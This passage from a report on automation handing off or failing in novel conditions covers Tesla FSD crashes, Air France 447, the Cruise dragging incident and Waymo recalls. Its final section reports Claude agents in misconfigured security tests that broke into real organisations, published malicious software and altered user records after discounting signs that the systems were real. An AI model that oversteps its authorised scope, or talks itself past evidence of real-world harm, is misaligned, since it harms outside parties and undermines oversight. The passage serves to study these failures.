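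Nine crashes among 3.2 million cars do not give a failure rate without the number of miles driven with FSD on. NHTSA has asked Tesla for that number, but the documents the agency has released do not include it. The true number of crashes may also be higher, because Tesla said that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented a uniform search for them. Ford also missed crashes at first, learning of the San Antonio collision two weeks later from the driver's post on an internet forum, and of the Philadelphia one a month later from the NTSB.

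Details of the nine Tesla crashes are scarce. Seven have numbered entries in NHTSA's public crash data, but Tesla has generally withheld the narratives as confidential. Without confidence scores, outsiders cannot tell whether the detector produced a rising score that stayed below its threshold or registered nothing. Lowering the threshold might fix the first problem, but the second would need better training data or another sensor. Ford's scores are also incomplete, because the module that should have saved them in San Antonio recorded nothing about the crash, possibly after losing power.

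Drivers' actions also complicate the evidence. NHTSA's letter covers any crash in poor visibility in which FSD was on at some point in the 15 seconds beforehand, so a driver may have taken over, or overridden the braking with the accelerator, before impact. Other drivers notice the glare and take over in time, which prevents crashes that might have exposed a failure of the detector, and those cases are not counted.

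## Crash investigation: Air France 447 and control handed back to the crew

The cars in the last section kept going because their software never recognised a threat, but the automation on Air France flight 447 did detect a problem. Early on 1 June 2009, the Airbus A330 was over the Atlantic, flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, when its speed measurements became inconsistent. The computers rejected them and returned control to the two pilots in the cockpit. The aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds later, killing all 216 passengers and 12 crew.

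The BEA, France's air accident investigation bureau, took almost two years to find the wreckage, which lay 3,900 metres down. Both flight recorders were still readable, so the BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) gives the time of most events to the second.

### How ice crystals led to a handover

An aircraft measures its airspeed with Pitot probes, forward-facing tubes that catch the oncoming air. The faster the aircraft flies, the more the pressure in the tube exceeds that of the surrounding air, and a computer converts the difference into a speed. The A330 has three probes, which supply separate channels for the captain's display, the copilot's display and the standby instrument. Each probe has a heater and drain holes, but near storm clouds at high altitude, ice crystals can enter a tube faster than the heater can clear them. The measured pressure then drops, so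 the calculated speed falls even though the aircraft has not slowed. In the BEA's example, an A330 flying at 272 knots would display 97. The blockage usually clears within a minute or two.

The conditions were novel for the probes. The European icing standard covered supercooled water droplets up to 30,000 feet, and flight 447 was cruising at 35,000. Airbus had added its own ice-crystal tests starting in 1995, but no wind tunnel could reproduce every condition an aircraft might meet, and scientists still knew little about the size and density of the crystals.

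The flight-control computers compared three airspeed readings, so they could reject faulty ones without detecting the ice itself. They normally used the middle value. If one reading strayed too far from the other two, they discarded it and averaged the remaining pair. If that pair then diverged, they discarded both. Another check reacted when the speed in use fell by more than 30 knots in one second.

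At 2:10:05 UTC, the autopilot disconnected. The autothrust, which sets engine power, disconnected within about five seconds and left the engines at their current power. The flight controls also changed from "normal law" to "alternate law". On an A330, the pilot's sidestick sends electrical signals to computers, and a control law is the set of rules that converts those signals into movements of the surfaces on the wings and tail. Normal law limits the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. Beyond a critical angle, the wing stalls, meaning it loses lift. Normal law prevents this even if a pilot holds the stick fully back. Alternate law removes that protection and leaves only a stall warning. The version of alternate law that applied here also made the aircraft respond to sideways stick movements in a way the pilots were not used to.

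### From disconnection to impact

The captain had left to rest about eight minutes earlier. He had listened to the copilots' briefing but had given them no instructions for the band of storms ahead, and he had not said in front of both of them which one was in charge. The pilot flying, in the right seat, was 32 and had 807 hours on the A330 and its sister model, the A340. The pilot monitoring, in the left seat, was 37 and had 4,479. Before the handover, the pilot flying had repeatedly suggested climbing above the cloud.

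The table combines the BEA's timings with details from Lacagnina (2012), in *Sustained Stall*, a summary for the Flight Safety Foundation's magazine.

| Time (UTC) | Aircraft and alerts | Crew |
|---|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | Autopilot disconnects; alternate law begins; aircraft rolls right | Pilot flying says "I have the controls" and raises the nose |
| 2:10:10 to 2:10:13 | Two stall warnings, each under a second | Pilot monitoring asks "What is that?" |
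| 2:10:16 | Displayed speeds are false | Pilot monitoring says "we've lost the speeds" |
| 2:10:27 | Aircraft climbs steeply | Pilot monitoring says "Go back down" twice |
| 2:10:36 | Left display shows a correct speed again, 223 knots | Pilot flying has lowered the nose, but not enough to stop the climb |
| 2:10:51 | Continuous stall warning begins at about 37,500 feet | Pilot flying selects full thrust and raises the nose; pilot monitoring is calling the captain |
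| 2:11:38 | Aircraft is falling after a peak of about 38,000 feet | Pilot flying says he has no control; pilot monitoring briefly takes over |
| 2:11:42 | Stall warning stops within seconds; descent reaches about 10,000 feet per minute | Captain returns |
| 2:12:02 | All recorded speeds are invalid | Pilot monitoring says "we have no valid indications" |
| About 2:12:17 | Speeds become valid; stall warning resumes | Pilot flying lowers the nose |
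| 2:14:17 | Ground-proximity warnings begin | – |
| 2:14:28 | Recordings end, with the nose 16 degrees up | – |

The loss of the speed readings did not by itself put the aircraft in immediate danger. The BEA simulated the first 54 seconds after 2:10:00 without the pilot's inputs and found that the aircraft would have banked gradually to the left, with only small changes in pitch and altitude. Instead, the pilot flying raised the nose to 11 degrees in ten seconds. The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet per minute, a rate it could reach at that altitude only by losing speed.

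The original fault was also short. The left display showed a false speed for 29 seconds and recovered 15 seconds before the continuous stall warning began. The right display took longer, partly because the monitoring pilot switched it to the standby channel when its own channel was about to recover. All three displayed speeds agreed again about 15 seconds after the stall warning began, but the aircraft never came out of the stall.

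### What the crew could learn from the handover

The loss of the autopilot set off a red message and a "cavalry charge" sound, so the crew could hardly have missed it. The ECAM, a central screen that lists faults and usually the actions to take, then filled with messages about lost functions, including the autothrust and normal law. It showed a maximum speed but no minimum, which may have suggested that flying too fast was the main danger. No message stated that the measured speeds disagreed or directed the crew to the right checklist.

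Airbus had designed the check that triggered alternate law to catch events such as the icing of several probes, so the computers had more specific information about the fault than the screen showed. The aircraft also sent fault messages automatically to Air France. When asked about them about three hours after the crash, an officer at the airline's maintenance centre said the problem seemed to be in the Pitot probes.

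Both pilots remarked on the speeds about 11 seconds after the disconnection, so they had worked out part of the problem. The procedure for unreliable airspeed required them to switch off the remaining automatic functions and set a known pitch and engine power, which keep an aircraft at a safe speed even when nobody can read it. Neither pilot called for the procedure. They had practised the failure in a simulator a few months earlier, but at low altitude, with no ECAM messages and no surprise. The BEA's *Safety Investigation into the accident on 1 June 2009* (2011) found that the copilots had received no high-altitude training in the procedure or in flying by hand.

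The crew also had other alerts to attend to. In the 46 seconds between the autopilot's disconnection and the continuous stall warning, the altitude alert sounded for 34 seconds.

The flight director may have done more harm. Its two crossbars on each pilot's main display show how to fly a calculated path. The bars disappeared when too few speeds were valid and returned automatically when two of them agreed again. At first they showed the pilot how to return towards the cruising altitude. From 2:10:26 they indicated a climb of 6,000 feet per minute, close to the aircraft's actual rate, and from 2:10:47 to 2:11:40 a climb of 1,400 feet per minute. They therefore indicated a climb during nearly all of the continuous stall warning. The BEA thought the pilot had probably tried to follow them, perhaps believing that they would hold the cruising altitude. The flight director's new mode appeared on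 the display, but neither pilot called it out.

### Why the stall warning stopped

The first two stall warnings were genuine but were cut short to less than a second each, which made them easy to dismiss as spurious. The angle that triggers the warning depends on the aircraft's Mach number, its speed relative to the speed of sound. All three probes were probably blocked, so the measured Mach number was far too low. This raised the trigger angle to about 10 degrees and silenced the alarm. According to the BEA, the alarm should have continued for about two more seconds and then sounded again.

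The next stall warning lasted 54 seconds, and nobody in the cockpit mentioned it. It stopped just after the captain came in, when the angle of attack had passed 40 degrees and the stall was deeper than before. The angle-of-attack sensors need a strong airflow, so the system treated their readings as invalid whenever all three measured speeds were below 60 knots. This rule was meant partly to prevent spurious warnings. Flight 447 was stalled so severely, and at such an extreme attitude, that the measured speeds fell below this limit and the warning stopped.

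When the pilot flying lowered the nose at about 2:12:17, the speeds rose, the readings became valid and the stall alarm returned. Lowering the nose was the right action, but it restarted an alarm that raising the nose had silenced. The pattern was not consistent, because two of the later restarts coincided with nose-up inputs. The cockpit had no angle-of-attack display, so pilots who doubted the alarm could not check it directly. The BEA concluded that the alarm's stopping and starting made the captain's analysis harder.

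A rule meant partly to prevent false alarms suppressed a response when it was needed, as with Uber's delayed alert and Ford's restricted braking. On flight 447, this happened after the automation had correctly handed control back to the crew.

### Earlier crews who met the same fault

The BEA examined 13 earlier cases in which A330s or A340s lost reliable speed readings in cruise. The autopilot disconnected in all 13, and in 12 the controls stayed in alternate law for the rest of the flight. Stall warnings sounded in nine. The longest continuous loss of valid speed readings lasted 3 minutes 20 seconds, far longer than on flight 447's left display. All 13 aircraft nevertheless stayed within their safe limits. Most crews held their altitude to within about 1,000 feet, while five deliberately descended after a stall warning, one by 3,500 feet.

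These crews mostly kept the aircraft's attitude steady or descended, which was enough for them to survive until the ice cleared. The BEA found no sign that any of them had applied the procedure, and four had not correctly identified the problem.

A 2003 incident on an A330 of the Brazilian airline TAM began much more like flight 447. Both pilots pulled the nose up, one of them as far as the stick would go, and the stall warning sounded several times. This crew responded by pushing the nose down hard, and the altitude varied by less than 600 feet over four minutes.

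The incidents also exposed a weakness in comparing sensors. In two of the 13 cases, the crew re-engaged the autopilot while two speed readings agreed but were both wrong. Ice can block two probes to a similar degree, so agreement between sensors is strong evidence only if they are unlikely to fail in the same way.

These cases give only a rough idea of how often such handovers fail, because the BEA chose them for their available crew reports and recorded data. Airbus told the European regulator, EASA, in December 2008 that it knew of 17 temporary probe blockages on its long-range aircraft since 2003. If each had led to a handover, flight 447 would be the one fatal outcome in 18, or about 6%. Unreported incidents would lower that figure. Even a procedure that rarely fails can be too risky when a failure kills everyone on board.

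### Competing explanations

Airbus argued in court that the pilots' mistakes alone caused the crash. The BEA's sequence of causes gives this view some support, because every item after the inconsistent airspeed readings concerns the crew. These items include inappropriate control inputs, failure to connect the loss of airspeed readings with the correct procedure, and failure to diagnose the stall. The earlier incidents also support Airbus's view, since other crews received the same handover and landed safely.

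But the BEA also concluded that, on several points, a different crew would have reacted in the same way. Earlier crews had not used the procedure either, and almost all of those who heard a stall warning had found it surprising and irrelevant, so replacing the pilots who made these mistakes is unlikely to prevent others from repeating them.

The BEA attributed the pilot's first, excessive inputs to startle, an involuntary reaction to a sudden event, which researchers have since studied in simulators. *Startle Effect* (Jackman, 2012) describes a similar case two years after the crash, in which an A340 pilot pulled the nose up for six seconds when an overspeed warning sounded and afterwards did not remember doing so. Startle is a weaker explanation for inputs that last minutes, and the BEA said the persistence of the nose-up inputs was harder to understand.

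The pilot may have thought the aircraft was flying too fast. He said so 51 seconds after the continuous stall warning began, then cut the engines to idle and tried to extend the speedbrakes. Pilots learn in theory classes that excessive speed can also cause a stall and shaking, but Airbus aircraft of this type shake when stalled, not at high speed. The noise of the air and a misleading speed-trend arrow may have reinforced his impression.

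The training and interface explanations overlap. The BEA criticised training exercises that pilots could predict, and it thought the stream of ECAM messages made one fault look like many. A clearer message might not have saved the flight, because the crew already knew the speeds were wrong. If a message had named the cause, they could have seen that the other faults followed from it and known which checklist to use, but they would still have had to lower the nose.

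The probes had a known history of problems. In 2001 the French authorities ordered airlines to replace the A330's original probes. Flight 447 had one of the approved replacement models, made by Thales. In September 2007 Airbus recommended, but did not require, that airlines replace that model with a newer Thales one. Air Caraïbes changed all of its A330 probes after two incidents in 2008. In February 2009 Thales ran tests and found that the newer model performed better in ice, though no wind tunnel could reproduce all real conditions. On 30 March 2009, two months before the crash, EASA concluded that it did not need to make the change mandatory.

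That decision depended on pilots responding correctly. Airbus had rated sudden false drops in indicated speed as "major", the second of four severity levels, because crews had a procedure and training for them. In effect, Airbus had judged that h, the chance of a wrong response to the call, was low, although by early 2009 there were records of incidents in which crews had not used the procedure.

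### The court rulings

French courts have disagreed about whether failings by Airbus and Air France caused the deaths. Investigating judges dismissed the case in 2019, but a higher court sent it to trial in 2021. In April 2023 the trial court acquitted both companies. According to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026), the trial court found errors of "imprudence" but no indisputable causal link with the accident.

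The Paris Court of Appeal reversed that judgment on 21 May 2026. It convicted both companies of involuntary manslaughter and fined each the maximum of €225,000 (Cour d'appel de Paris summary, 2026). It held them "solely and entirely responsible", according to France 24's *French court finds Air France, Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter* (2026).

The court first found that a message explaining the origin of the failure within the first seconds of the handover would have let the crew respond properly, and that Airbus should have introduced one after the first incidents involving three probes (*Les fautes retenues*, Cour d'appel de Paris, 2026). It also faulted Airbus for having no stall-recovery procedure, for underrating the severity of the failure and for not keeping airlines informed. The court held that a higher rating would have made it possible to ground the aircraft. It faulted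 Air France for inadequate training and for making too little use of its own crews' reports of similar incidents in 2008 and 2009. It found that each fault had contributed to the deaths indirectly but with certainty, and it rejected the argument that only the pilots were to blame.

The BEA's findings do not settle this dispute, because the agency does not apportion blame. The courts had to decide what the crew would have done with a better message or better training, which the recordings cannot show. The appeal court was more certain about this than the technical evidence justifies.

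In *Crash du vol AF447* (2026), the French pilots' union SNPL welcomed the ruling. Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026) quotes Daniele Lamy, who lost her son and leads the victims' association, as saying that justice had "absolutely been done". Airbus announced an appeal to the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for such cases, which reviews questions of law, and Air France said it would appeal too. Airbus' *AF447 Flight* (2026) stresses that the verdict contradicts the 2019 dismissal, the 2023 acquittal and the prosecution's own submissions at the first trial. The Court of Cassation does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026.

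### Aircraft that did not hand over

In other accidents, the automation kept acting on a false measurement. In 1996 a Boeing 757 of the Turkish airline Birgenair took off from the Dominican Republic with a Pitot probe blocked, probably by insects. As the aircraft climbed, the captain's display showed a falsely high speed. In response, the autopilot raised the nose and the autothrottle reduced power, which slowed the aircraft towards a stall. By the time the crew disconnected the autopilot, the aircraft was losing speed and altitude, and it crashed into the sea. The commission of inquiry still gave the crew's failure to recognise the approaching stall as the probable cause.

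The Boeing 737 MAX had a flight-control function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when the measured angle of attack was too high. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time and did not compare their readings. False readings from a single sensor caused it to push the nose down repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. The pilots received other alerts, including one for disagreeing airspeeds, but none indicated that MCAS was active, and it did not shut off when the angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. Boeing later changed MCAS to compare both sensors and stay inactive if they differ too much.

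The A330 already made that kind of comparison in 2009. The system satisfied the first three of the four questions, because the icing was visible in the speed data, the computers calculated the disagreement between the readings, and the disagreement triggered a handover to the crew. It failed the fourth, which is whether the crew could act in time. The pilots were surprised, had not practised the failure at high altitude and had no clear statement of its cause.

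Automation could also do more to stabilise an aircraft before handing control to the crew. The A330 held its engine power but left pitch and roll to a startled pilot. The BEA's simulation suggests that holding the nose and wings steady for half a minute might have carried the aircraft through the worst of the icing. However, the locked engine power was too low to sustain level flight, so the aircraft would slowly have lost speed, and somebody would still have had to take over with a correct understanding of the fault.

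## Company reports and recall filings: driverless taxis

When something goes wrong, a driverless taxi depends first on its fallback manoeuvre and then on staff in a remote centre. In October 2023, a driverless taxi in San Francisco dragged an injured woman along the road while performing a fallback manoeuvre.

### The Cruise collision

At 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of an empty taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi ran over her, stopped, and then pulled forward with her underneath. Cruise commissioned the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate the company's conduct and Exponent, an engineering consultancy, to find the technical causes. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines their findings into one timeline, which this table condenses.

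| Seconds from taxi's impact | Taxi's speed (mph) | Event | Software's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | 5.5 | Pedestrian enters the crosswalk against the signal | Predicts that she will cross the taxi's lane; keeps accelerating |
| −5.3 | 13.5 | She leaves the taxi's lane, then stops in the Nissan's | Keeps accelerating; does not consider that the Nissan might hit her |
| −2.9 | 17.6 | Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph | Holds speed; loses continuous track of her 0.9 seconds later |
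| −0.78 | 18.4 | She enters the taxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead | Does not brake |
| −0.25 | 19.1 | – | Orders braking and steering |
| 0 | 18.6 | Taxi hits her | Registers a side impact |
| 1.78 | 0 | Taxi stops with her underneath | Starts to pull over 0.05 seconds later |
| 5.8 | – | A front wheel has been slipping | Enters a degraded mode and slows |
| 8.8 | 0 | Taxi stops for good | – |

The software correctly predicted that the pedestrian would clear the taxi's lane, so the taxi more than doubled its speed while she was still in front of it. The predicted paths of the pedestrian and the Nissan also showed that they might collide, but the software did not consider collisions between other road users, so a pedestrian thrown sideways from the next lane was a novel condition. Cruise staff called tracking her through the first impact "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". Exponent nevertheless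 listed the failure to anticipate her return to the lane as a contributing factor, and found that braking when she re-entered it would have avoided contact.

When the taxi braked, the software was no longer tracking her as a pedestrian. It had detected occupied space ahead and treated it as a possible person. This rule was more cautious than Uber's in Tempe, but it took effect so late that the taxi slowed by only 0.5 mph before impact.

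The collision detector then relied on tracking data from the moments before impact. At such close range, the taxi's own body blocked much of its lidar's view of the pedestrian, and the detector wrongly registered a side impact. The software responded by pulling out of the traffic lane, partly because of an error in its map. The taxi dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. Her legs were visible to a side camera throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them.

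A fallback manoeuvre is supposed to protect people when normal driving has failed, but this one relied on the same mistaken assessment of the scene. The taxi had already stopped, and staying stopped would have been safer. A much simpler check, which used no information about the pedestrian's location, limited the harm. The software detected that a wheel was slipping and slowed the taxi, which might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet. Other signs in the log might have supported an earlier stop, but only a replay could test them.

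The taxi also contacted remote staff within five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already pulling over. One of them reported seeing the pedestrian flung onto the hood, so a person with authority to approve the manoeuvre would probably have refused. Koopman argues that the taxi should have waited for that approval, and suggests that criticism of earlier Cruise taxis for blocking traffic may have influenced the design. Under the rule for calling a human, a brief wait would do little harm compared with the risk of moving a car that has just hit somebody.

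A company's account of an incident can be misleading. Cruise left the dragging out of its required one-day report to NHTSA and its ten-day report, so anyone relying on those filings would have missed the failed fallback. More than 100 people at the company already knew about the dragging when managers were briefing regulators and the press. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October. Cruise included the dragging in its 30-day report on 2 November, when it also recalled 950 vehicles.

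Koopman recommends assuming that the commissioned reports, too, present Cruise as favourably as possible. Exponent's report is also heavily redacted. But most of the technical details above are unfavourable to Cruise, which makes them easier to believe.

### Waymo's recalls

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, filed at least five recalls between December 2025 and November 2026. It owns all the affected cars, so it can carry out a recall by updating their software or restricting where they drive.

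| Filed | Condition | Vehicles | Reported events | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 December 2025 | Stopped school buses | 3,067 | 12 citations, no collisions | Software, completed 17 November 2025 |
| 6 May 2026 | Flooded higher-speed roads | 3,791 | One car drove on after detecting flood water | Restrictions based on weather and maps; final remedy in development when filed |
| 12 June 2026 | Freeway construction zones | 3,871 | At least 13 entries | Software, completed 29 June 2026 |
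| 19 November 2026 | Closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | 11 entries, no collisions | No freeway driving; final remedy in development |
| 19 November 2026 | Police hand signals | 4,488 | One collision | Software, completed 6 November 2026 |

### School buses

Waymo's cars sometimes slowed or stopped for a school bus with flashing lights or an extended stop arm, then set off again too soon, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) to NHTSA. The software already had features to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how it predicted other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the software sometimes treated a waiting car as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, so the car moved off.

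The novel condition arose inside the software, where existing features began to receive a different kind of prediction. An out-of-distribution detector running on the camera images would probably not have flagged a school bus. Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October 2025 while analysing a rise in school bus incidents across the fleet. Before deciding on a recall, Waymo's safety board also reviewed how often human drivers pass school buses improperly.

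NHTSA had opened an investigation on 17 October in response to media reports, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). In a letter described by The Robot Report, the school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 illegal passes, including one moments after a student had crossed in front of the car. The NTSB is also investigating the Austin incidents, including one on 12 January 2026, almost two months after Waymo finished the update.

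In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether the update had worked. Most of the incidents occurred after Waymo had completed the update, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The update may still have reduced the rate of incidents. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months, whereas nearly a year passed between the update and the query, so the later period could contain most of the incidents even if the weekly rate had fallen by more than half. The later incidents may also have a different cause, which the query is meant to determine.

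Outsiders cannot calculate the rate, because NHTSA's filing marks the total number of incidents as confidential. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points this out and quotes Waymo as saying it has received no citations since March. Citations are an incomplete measure, because someone has to record a violation and decide to cite it.

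### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an unoccupied Waymo detected floodwater that might be impassable on a 40 mph road and continued at reduced speed, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The recall covers software going back to March 2022, so the weakness may have existed for four years before this incident exposed it.

The detection was connected to the car's speed, but it did not reliably make the car stop on higher-speed roads. The filing gives no reason for this design, though the danger of stopping on a fast road might explain it. Waymo restricted operations the same day at times and in places with a higher risk of flooding. When NHTSA acknowledged the recall, it listed the final remedy as not yet supplied.

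### Construction zones and closed lanes

Waymo has tried several times to keep its cars out of closed freeway lanes. In April 2026, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones, five of them on the same day. The company restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to improve awareness of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the problem to software that failed to recognise the zones, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.

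Waymo again restricted freeway driving, and began to resume it on 25 June with new software. The update improved recognition of construction zones. It also made some use of the car's own uncertainty, by slowing the car when it detected that it might be in a zone. Waymo also gave remote staff more ability to help a car that had entered one.

*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that cars entered closed lanes eight more times between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November, Waymo updated its software to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. Three days later, three cars entered lanes that workers had marked with cones, according to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in any of the eleven incidents.

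These cars share software, so one confusing road layout can cause several of them to make the same mistake. The eleven entries are therefore weaker evidence than eleven independent failures would be. Shared software also means Waymo could learn from the first car's mistake and keep the others away. Whether it had time to do this depends on how closely the entries followed one another.

The three cars had entered a construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. In a separate incident, a Waymo on Highway 280 tried to pass police officers who were slowing traffic. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the DMV barred the company from California freeways starting 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then withdrew from freeways nationwide. It had been using them in the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix,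 Miami and Austin, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the California restriction will last until Waymo corrects the problems.

### Police hand signals

The other November recall followed a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic. The Waymo followed the officer's directions, but something then temporarily blocked its view of the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). A cautious driver would wait for the officer to reappear. If the software instead treated the officer's disappearance as the end of the instruction, the error resembles Cruise's loss of the pedestrian, who was also still nearby.

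### Narrowing the domain as a remedy

Waymo responded to problems with flooded roads and closed lanes by narrowing its cars' operational design domain, the conditions in which they are designed to drive. After the flood, it used weather-related controls and map changes to keep cars away from fast roads that were likely to flood. In November, it excluded freeways altogether.

The company decides in advance where its cars may go, so these restrictions do not depend on the software detecting its own uncertainty and can prevent even errors it would make with high confidence. They are also quick to impose, since a company can close a road to its fleet long before engineers find and correct a fault.

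Banning driverless taxis from freeways has the same effect as having them decline every freeway trip, however confident they are. A ban can be the better choice when a car's confidence doesn't help distinguish dangerous cases from safe ones, as in the earlier example of a system that always reports 0.99. But it also prevents freeway trips that would have gone well, and some of those trips will move to city streets, which have their own risks.

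Narrower exclusions restrict service less but require better information. A map can include planned roadworks but not a closure that police set up a minute ago. The three entries after the 6 November update suggest that Waymo could not reliably steer its cars around closed lanes while they still used freeways. The full ban is easier to enforce because the company only has to know which roads are freeways.

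Waymo introduced both of these restrictions after its cars had failed. A company can exclude only the conditions it has thought of, so narrowing the domain is better at preventing a repeat than a first failure in a novel condition.

### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo says its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, as Rivers notes. In December 2025, it also claimed twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025).

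Crash-rate comparisons between driverless taxis and human drivers divide the number of crashes of a given severity by the miles each group drove. Waymo describes its human benchmarks as statistically comparable. This requires both groups to drive on similar roads and the same kinds of crash to count for both. Human drivers leave many minor collisions unreported, which would make them look safer than they are, but this matters less for serious crashes.

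If the figures are even roughly right, Waymo's cars prevent many injuries. The recalls are consistent with those figures, because nearly all the events they describe ended without a collision and would not be counted as crashes.

But an average over all miles is a poor measure of safety in rare conditions. Suppose closed lanes make up one mile in 100,000, and a driverless car is 50 times as likely as a human to crash there. Its overall crash rate would rise by only about 0.05% of the human rate. So a fleet can be much safer than human drivers on average and still be an unacceptable danger to road workers.

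### What the filings leave out

None of Waymo's three filings on school buses, floods and construction zones includes a confidence score. The form has a space for any warning that can precede the defect, and it is blank in all three. As with Tesla's detector, outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the seven cars that drove between the cones in May had low confidence that the lane was open or detected nothing unusual.

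The filings also omit the unfamiliar situations that the cars handled well. Eleven entries into closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November would be a failure rate of 1.1% if Waymo's cars encountered 1,000 such lanes in that period, but 0.011% if they encountered 100,000. Data on the successes would also show how often any possible warning sign would give a false alarm. Some of those successes presumably involved cars that stopped and requested help from remote staff, as many did during a power cut in San Francisco, but counting them is not the purpose of a recall filing.

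## Incident reports: software agents acting on a false assumption

A software agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a command line or a web browser, to act over many steps, reading the result of each action before choosing the next. Many agents also write out their reasoning as they work, so investigators can check it for doubts that a crash log or a recall filing would not contain. This reasoning may be incomplete or misleading, but in some incidents from 2026 it shows an agent raising the right question and then carrying on.

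### Security tests that reached real companies

In 2026 the AI company Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to find secret information hidden on a fictional target's machines. Irregular, an outside company, had built the test environments. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the environments connected to the internet. None of the prompts specified which systems were in scope.

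A September assessment by Anthropic covers seven runs, each with about 10 to 34 hours of active work and no human involvement. The Opus 4.7 row below describes the most aggressive of four runs against the same company.

| Model | Assumption in its reasoning | What it did | Why it stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | The internet was simulated | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed; accessed a security company's database | Session timed out |
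| Internal research model | The internet was a sealed replica | Broke into an unrelated company's system | Recognised a real company |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | The target was real but part of the exercise | Downloaded and altered user records | Target stopped responding |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | The systems belonged to the exercise | Entered an outside party's system and read one person's data | Used up its allowance of text |

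The novel condition was an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no intended solution within its scope. Anthropic had never tested its models on an exercise like this.

### How the models discounted the evidence

Mythos 5 planned to publish its software on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python packages. It encountered real web domains, genuine security certificates and a registration page with bot protection. At action 81 it wrote that this protection "smells like the REAL internet". At action 82 it wrote that publishing to the real PyPI would be an attack and unacceptable, but then concluded that the internet was probably simulated. When security companies' scanners installed its package, it described the scanners as scripted actors in the exercise.

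Anthropic later showed each tool output from the run, without its context, to separate copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model clearly made that judgment in its reasoning about 1% of the time.

Some of this gap is reasonable, because the copies had not read the false statement that there was no internet access. A reader who trusts that statement should discount the first few contrary signs. But if the reader starts out 99% sure of a simulation, and each new sign is independent and twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation, seven signs are enough to make the real internet the more likely explanation, since 2⁷ = 128 outweighs the starting odds of 99 to 1. Mythos 5 took 1,881 actions and never systematically tested whether it was on the real internet.

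The model's stated doubt also shrank as the run went on. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Around action 70, shortly after it settled on its plan, up to 88% of its answers acknowledged this possibility. The share fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero when the model published the package, around action 1,400. Someone who asked just before the harm would have been reassured, even though the same question would probably have revealed the doubt earlier in the run.

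After its target machine shut down, the research model considered the question for much longer, using about 50,000 tokens (small chunks of text) to reason about whether the internet it could reach was real. The evidence was mixed, since some replies arrived implausibly fast for a real network. But separate copies of the model judged that 66% of the evidence pointed to a real internet, compared with 31% in the original reasoning. In 75% of Anthropic's replays of this stage, the model wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation.

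Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that it had reached a real company, but wrongly assumed that it had permission to attack because the company was reachable from the exercise and had nearly the same name as the fictional target. Questions about ownership or permission appeared in its reasoning in only 1.5% of replays.

The early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable, recognised that the task was now impossible and issued a command to abort. This command was a form of self-triggered escalation, but a second misconfiguration left the test software with no working way to receive it. The model tried to give up seven more times, and looked for other routes to the target between attempts.

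### Anthropic's two diagnoses

In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) called the first three incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of the models' alignment. (A harness is the software that runs a test.) Anthropic withdrew that judgement in its September assessment, which described two forms of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which a model reads evidence selectively in ways that justify its actions, and recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment and no goals beyond the assigned exercises.

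The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* instead attributes the problem to the supply chain for evaluations, because one partner had built all four tests. That explains how the models reached real systems, but not why they continued after seeing evidence that the systems were real.

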